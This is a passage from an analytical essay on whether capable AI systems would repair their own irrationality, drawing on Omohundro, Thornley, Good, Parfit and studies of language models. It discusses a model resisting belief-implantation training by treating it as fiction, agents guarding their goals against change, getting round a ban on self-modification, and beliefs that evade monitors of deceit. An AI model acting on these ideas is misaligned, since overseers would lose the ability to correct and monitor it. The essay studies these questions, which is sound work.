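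Slocum and colleagues found one reliable defence against false beliefs. When they trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true, and then removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers, apparently because it had learned to play a part. A future model that recognised what its trainers were doing might protect its beliefs in the same way, by treating the training documents as fiction while it learned to predict them.

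Sutradhar and Roger also expect the task to become harder because more capable models have firmer prior beliefs and are better at examining their own thinking. These models may therefore notice more often that a claim in the tag conflicts with what they know. It is unclear whether training on more false claims would make up for this.

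## Whether a capable system would repair its own irrationality

A system that notices a conflict among its beliefs still needs a reason to fix it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any capable machine would have one. He claimed that machines with quite different goals would share certain drives, including one to become more rational, unless something counteracted them. If he is right, a highly capable machine might start out deluded but would probably become more rational over time.

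### Why a machine might want to be rational

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A system with a goal looks for actions that serve it, and changing its own software is one of them. A better way of learning would help with everything it does afterwards, so it is worth a lot.
2. Inconsistent choices waste resources, and false beliefs spoil plans. A delivery robot that thinks a closed bridge is open will set off for the bridge.
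3. An agent can be sure of avoiding such waste only if it behaves as though it maximised expected utility and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. A system that examines its own design will therefore count each irrationality as a loss, and will remove it if the repair doesn't cost too much.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, which is based on the paper, Omohundro (2009) adds that competition already pushes people, firms and species to become more rational, because rivals look for irrational habits to exploit. But rivals can exploit only the weaknesses they have found, while a machine that studied its own design could also remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet.

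Omohundro (2008) doubts that programmers could prevent a machine from modifying itself. If they gave it a revulsion against altering its own code, for example, it might build a second machine to do the thinking it could not do itself. He also points out that people, who can barely alter their brains, have invented cognitive behavioural therapy, hypnosis and many drugs to improve how they function.

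According to Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a powerful system should aim to behave nearly as well as its resources allow, and should become more rational as it acquires more of them. It would not have to become a perfect reasoner, and would presumably keep any shortcut that saved more time than its errors wasted.

### The money pump

Omohundro's example of waste is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel without ending up better off.

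Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay 1 point for each trade to something it prefers. If it starts with A, a dealer could trade it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent would end up with A again, and the dealer would have gained 3 points.

| Swap | What the agent now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

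After three swaps that it regarded as improvements, the agent has what it started with, minus 3 points. If it has 30 points to spend, the dealer can take them all in ten rounds. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

An agent that can foresee the pump may escape it. Suppose it knows that the dealer will make these three offers, in this order, and then leave. It can reason backwards from the last offer. If it ever holds B, it will pay to exchange B for A, so accepting B would leave it with A. It prefers C to A, so it will refuse the second swap. It therefore pays 1 point to exchange A for C, which it prefers, and makes no further swaps, although its preferences are still circular.

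The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has designed more elaborate pumps that are meant to work even on agents who know every offer in advance. But his pumps for circular preferences assume that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This assumption has become central to the dispute about Omohundro's argument.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The third step relies on results often called "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent must either behave like an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose something worse in one respect and better in none. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems people usually cite shows this.

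The best-known theorem is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. Their theorem does not involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they apply to an agent's degrees of belief and place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding losses with maximising expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences already meet some of the conditions.

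One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions is completeness, which requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent could instead have what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, you would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it, but many people would still have no preference.

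A dealer might try to exploit the gap. You begin with the egg and the dollar. You have no preference between them and the album, so you might trade them for the album. You also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so you might then trade the album for the egg, leaving you a dollar poorer with nothing in return.

But your preferences don't force you to make either swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, this policy rules out accepting the egg alone. He shows that an agent can follow it without acting against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are not circular, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

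Some critics think Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any proof that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of waste, and several results fit that description. The dispute is partly about words. Thornley's example still shows that a machine could avoid being exploited without becoming an expected-utility maximiser, so Omohundro's argument does not establish that every capable system will become one.

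The criticism has less effect on the part of the argument about beliefs. A machine whose probabilities don't add up is open to a Dutch book, whatever its preferences. But removing the inconsistency would not make its beliefs true. A physicist who was 99% sure that the Earth is flat could lose a lot of money to someone who knew better, but he would think each bet was good when he made it and would see no fault to repair.

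### Whether an exploitable agent would want to change

An agent that knows it is exploitable might still decide not to change itself. Shops persuade people to buy overpriced extended warranties, but they can't usually sell the same person the same warranty repeatedly. An agent that could limit its losses in this way would have only a weak reason to redesign itself. If it expected to meet the dealer ten times, it could lose 30 points, so a repair that used up 50 points would not be worthwhile, and it would lose less by refusing to deal with him again.

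It is also unclear what the repaired agent should prefer. To break the circle, it would have to reverse or give up at least one of its three preferences, and each change is a loss by its present standards. A system with vague or conflicting values might worry that turning them into a single utility function would permanently discard something it cared about.

Defenders of Omohundro can reply that small losses add up over a long future, and that an agent could look for a repair that preserved most of what it valued. Many people know about their biases and do little to correct them, but defenders can say this is a poor test of the argument because people can't edit their own brains.

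Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives another reason for an AI not to modify itself. For example, an AI might value only the paper clips that it makes itself. If it builds a more capable AI and copies this goal into it, the new AI will value only the paper clips that the new AI makes. The two will then compete for steel, and the original will probably lose. Salib argues that an AI considering an improved version of itself would face much the same risks as people who build a powerful AI.

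On his account, the outcome depends on the order in which a system becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger, and ensure that its successor shares its goals. He thinks roughly human intelligence is enough to recognise the danger but not to solve the problem. If so, an AI at about that level would prefer to delay improving itself.

Omohundro also thinks self-modification is delicate, because a small accidental change to a system's goals could affect everything it did afterwards. He expects the system to modify itself anyway, but carefully.

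Many repairs don't require a successor. A system that makes mistakes in arithmetic can use a calculator, and one that misremembers its stock can check the shelves. Salib's argument is more convincing for deep changes to how a system weighs evidence, and correcting a stubborn delusion might require such a change.

### When the checker has the same fault

A system also has to find a fault before repairing it. Suppose a clerk makes random slips when adding up bills, and has a 90% chance of catching a slip each time he checks. After three independent checks, only one slip in a thousand remains. But if he believes that 7 × 8 is 54, he can check a bill that depends on it a hundred times and get the same wrong total.

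He might discover the mistake when the money in the till didn't match his records, depending on how he explained the difference. If he believed he never made arithmetic mistakes, he might conclude that a colleague was stealing.

A biased reasoner that demands too much of unwelcome evidence will probably do the same when someone tells it that it is biased. It may need a check that does not rely on the faulty part of its reasoning, such as a calculator or a second system that reasons differently. It also has to trust that check more than its own judgement, at least on the subject where it is biased.

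Self-correction may still work, because faults are often partial. A person who is vain about his driving may assess evidence about his cooking fairly. He could notice how he treats evidence in general and then apply the lesson to his driving. But a system that is better at finding faults in general will not necessarily be better at finding those that affect its search for faults.

### Why even a deluded agent should look

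A system that suspects no fault in itself may still have reason to collect evidence. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) notes that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and draws attention to Hosiasson's neglected early version of the argument, published in 1931.

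The short version of the proof in Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, compares two quantities. Let the *A*ⱼ be the available actions, and let the *E*ₖ be the possible answers to some question. Then

value of choosing now = max over *j* of [the sum over *k* of *P*(*E*ₖ) × EU(*A*ⱼ | *E*ₖ)]

value of looking first = the sum over *k* of *P*(*E*ₖ) × [max over *j* of EU(*A*ⱼ | *E*ₖ)]

An agent that learns the answer to a question before choosing can pick the best action for that answer. Its average result is at least as good as if it had chosen without knowing, when it would have had to take the same action whatever the answer was.

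Suppose a navigator is 80% sure that the Earth is flat and has to choose between two routes.

| Plan | If the Earth is flat | If the Earth is round | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-Earth route | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Round-Earth route | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Measure first, then choose | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without a measurement, the navigator takes the flat-Earth route and expects 4 points. If the navigator can first make a free and perfectly reliable measurement, the expected score is 10. Even a navigator who thinks the Earth is probably flat should want to measure, because finding out otherwise would prevent a disaster.

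The advantage of measuring shrinks as the navigator becomes more confident. If the probability of a flat Earth is *p*, and the flat-Earth route is the better of the two, the measurement is worth 30 × (1 − *p*) points. At 80% this is 6 points, but at 99.9% it is 0.03. If measuring means losing 1 point, a navigator who is more than about 97% sure won't do it. A navigator who is completely certain expects no benefit from measuring.

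The theorem therefore implies that a moderately deluded agent has good reason to seek the evidence that would correct it, while a severely deluded agent has hardly any. But a capable machine might be able to take measurements with little effort, and thousands of its plans might depend on the result. Even a small benefit to each plan could add up to enough to justify a measurement.

### When knowing more does harm

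Good's proof requires that acquiring the information uses no resources and doesn't change how good any of the actions would be. It also requires the agent's future self to update correctly and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. A system that handles evidence badly can't rely on its future self to do this. If it knew that it would overreact to a frightening rumour, it might be right not to listen to it.

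The result also holds only on average. True information can mislead, for example when a tourist hears that most of the week will be dry and leaves her umbrella behind on the one wet day.

Schwarz argues that the conclusion can fail even if the future self is perfectly rational. In one of his examples, you can read a crime novel or a biography, and you prefer the novel for its suspense. If you first read a summary that names the villain, you will prefer the biography. You are better off choosing without the summary, even though it is free.

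The usual defence is that learning has a hidden downside in such exceptions. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this defence as lore among Bayesians. The summary spoils the novel's suspense, and once you count that loss, you face an ordinary trade-off. This seems a reasonable way to treat the novel, but it makes the theorem less useful as advice, because you have to find out whether knowing something will have a downside before you know it.

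Other exceptions arise when someone can predict what you will do. In another of Schwarz's examples, you must choose a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to, and left the other box empty.

Suppose you think both predictions are equally likely. If you don't look out of the window, you will take the white box and expect $1 on average. If you look, you will become confident that she expected you to look, so you will take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth only 50 cents. You should therefore not look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money. This set-up is artificial for a person, but developers can predict what a machine will do by running a copy of it.

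Philosophers disagree about how far such cases damage the theorem. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem is not obvious and may be false, and that gathering evidence before acting is rational only when it lets your action depend on the answer to a question. In *Can free evidence be bad*, Bradley and Steele consider agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one who puts the chance of rain somewhere between 30 and 60% without settling on a number. They show that the theorem does not carry over to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

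A belief can also change the outcome it is about. In Vending-Bench's simulated shop, an agent that decided its business had closed stopped trading, which helped make the belief true. A false belief could help its holder, as when a nervous speaker performs better because she wrongly thinks the audience is friendly. A system that cared only about how well the speech went might prefer not to learn the truth until afterwards.

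### A robbery and a useful madness

Ignorance can also protect people from threats. A bank clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe can't reveal it, and a robber who knows this has less reason to threaten him. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) extends this idea in a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling.

A robber breaks into a house, and the owner calls the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber orders the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car to the police. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

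The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks him to continue. Threats no longer work on him, and he seems unlikely to remember the number of the car, so the robber's best option is to leave.

Parfit concludes that it was rational for the owner to make himself irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the owner to take an antidote.

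The philosopher David Gauthier thought that the owner's crazy behaviour was itself rational, because it came from a state that was good for him to be in. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies by changing the example so that the robber saw the owner take the drug and knows what it does. The owner no longer has to act crazily to convince him, but he still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does no good, so it seems very odd to call it rational. Parfit's account is more convincing, because it separates the decision to take the drug from the acts that follow.

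The distinction also applies to beliefs. Someone may have no evidence for a false belief but a practical reason to acquire it, perhaps because holding it would frighten off an enemy. If he succeeds, he is instrumentally rational in acquiring the belief but epistemically irrational in holding it.

### Would a machine take the drug?

A machine would benefit from being irrational in this way only if its opponent could tell that it was. The owner gains nothing from the drug if the robber thinks the owner is pretending. People can fake madness, but a machine might be able to show its state by letting an opponent inspect its code. It could also gain from sincerely believing a falsehood if somebody were monitoring its reasoning for signs of deceit.

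However, a machine often has better options than madness. It could put a time lock on the safe or irreversibly commit itself to ignoring threats, without changing its beliefs. Omohundro expects machines to protect their goals from change, with one exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even to its own detriment, and then show this desire to its opponent. This would make its threat of retaliation credible without any false belief.

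Such commitments can go badly wrong. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys. The second person makes himself disposed to ignore threats, which is a sensible way to preserve his freedom. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up over a coconut, and the second person will die because he is still disposed to ignore threats.

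A machine could limit this risk by arranging to restore its old self from a backup after an hour. But it would have to prevent its irrational self from cancelling the restoration. It would also be giving up good judgement in an emergency, when judgement tends to be most useful.

A capable machine might choose to be irrational for a time, but probably only if it faced an opponent who could inspect it and no simpler commitment would work. This is an exception to Omohundro's argument, but it seems less likely to cause lasting delusion than a fault the machine can't find or doesn't consider a fault.

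### Which faults would survive

Omohundro's argument works well for some faults and hardly at all for others.

| Fault | Could the system find it? | Would it want to repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Yes, by checking again | Yes, if checking is cheap |
| Inconsistent choices | Yes, if it compares them | Only if they cost more than the repair |
| A bias that leads to visible failures | Usually | Usually |
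| A bias in how it judges evidence of bias | Often not | Yes, if it recognised the bias |
| A very bad prior | Not by its own standards | No |
| A strange goal | Yes | No |

A system with a bad prior would normally reject an offer to replace it. Suppose it is 99% sure that the Earth is flat, and someone offers to reset its confidence to 50%. It could compare the two by how inaccurate it expects each to be, using the square of the difference between the probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the Earth is flat and 0 if it isn't. By its own estimate, the expected errors are

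keeping 99%: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.01

switching to 50%: 0.99 × 0.5² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25

To the system, the more open-minded setting looks about 25 times worse. It may still be willing to examine photographs, since evidence is worth having when there is no downside to getting it, and enough photographs would correct it. But a dogmatic prior can make looking seem disastrous, or account for every photograph in advance. The system would then neither switch settings nor be corrected by photographs.

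A capable system would be even less likely to repair a strange goal, because its drive to become rational would lead it to protect that goal. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that lets an arsonist talk it into wanting to burn books. That change would be a catastrophe by the agent's original standards, so it has a strong reason to prevent such changes. By the same reasoning, an agent that started out wanting to burn books would guard against becoming fond of them. Omohundro compares a carelessly designed chess robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. Becoming more rational would make the robot better at getting what it wants but wouldn't remove its obsession.

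### What present models repair

Today's language models provide only a limited test of whether a capable system would repair its own irrationality, because they don't normally rewrite their own weights. A model that corrects itself in one conversation will usually start the next with the same fault. Experiments can still show whether a model detects its errors when given the chance, and whether more capable models are more consistent.

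Models do best when they have something definite to check. Filbry and colleagues found that a chain of thought helped the models they tested obey the laws of probability. Asking a question twice, as Kalai and colleagues did, can reveal that an answer was a guess, although somebody has to arrange this.

Biases in judgement have been harder to correct. Extra reasoning did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's stories, where a stray number can sway a model without causing an arithmetic error that it could find. Extra reasoning also did little to weaken the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

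Consistency seems to grow with capability, judging by the results of Smolin and Wilder and of Ren and colleagues. This is impressive because a system that knows more has more beliefs that could conflict. A system with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs that could conflict, and one with 2,000 has nearly two million. A student who has just learned a new theory from a textbook may be more capable than before but less consistent, until she has connected it with what she already knew.

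But the larger models that Slocum and colleagues tested were no better at resisting implanted falsehoods. The two findings are compatible, because a system can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Neither finding shows that the models wanted to be rational. Developers train models to give good answers, and this would tend to make the answers more consistent even if the models had no drive to improve themselves.

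Pressure to be consistent can even make a belief worse. When a questioner pointed out that Claude Mythos 5's doubts about the simulation conflicted with its attack, the model played down the doubts, which made its position more consistent and its belief less accurate.

People made the clearest repair of a bias in these cases, when Anthropic trained a version of the model to accept failure. But the company had earlier released a version without such training because employees found it more usable. Omohundro expected competition to remove irrationality wherever rivals could exploit it, but customers may prefer a product whose faults they haven't noticed.
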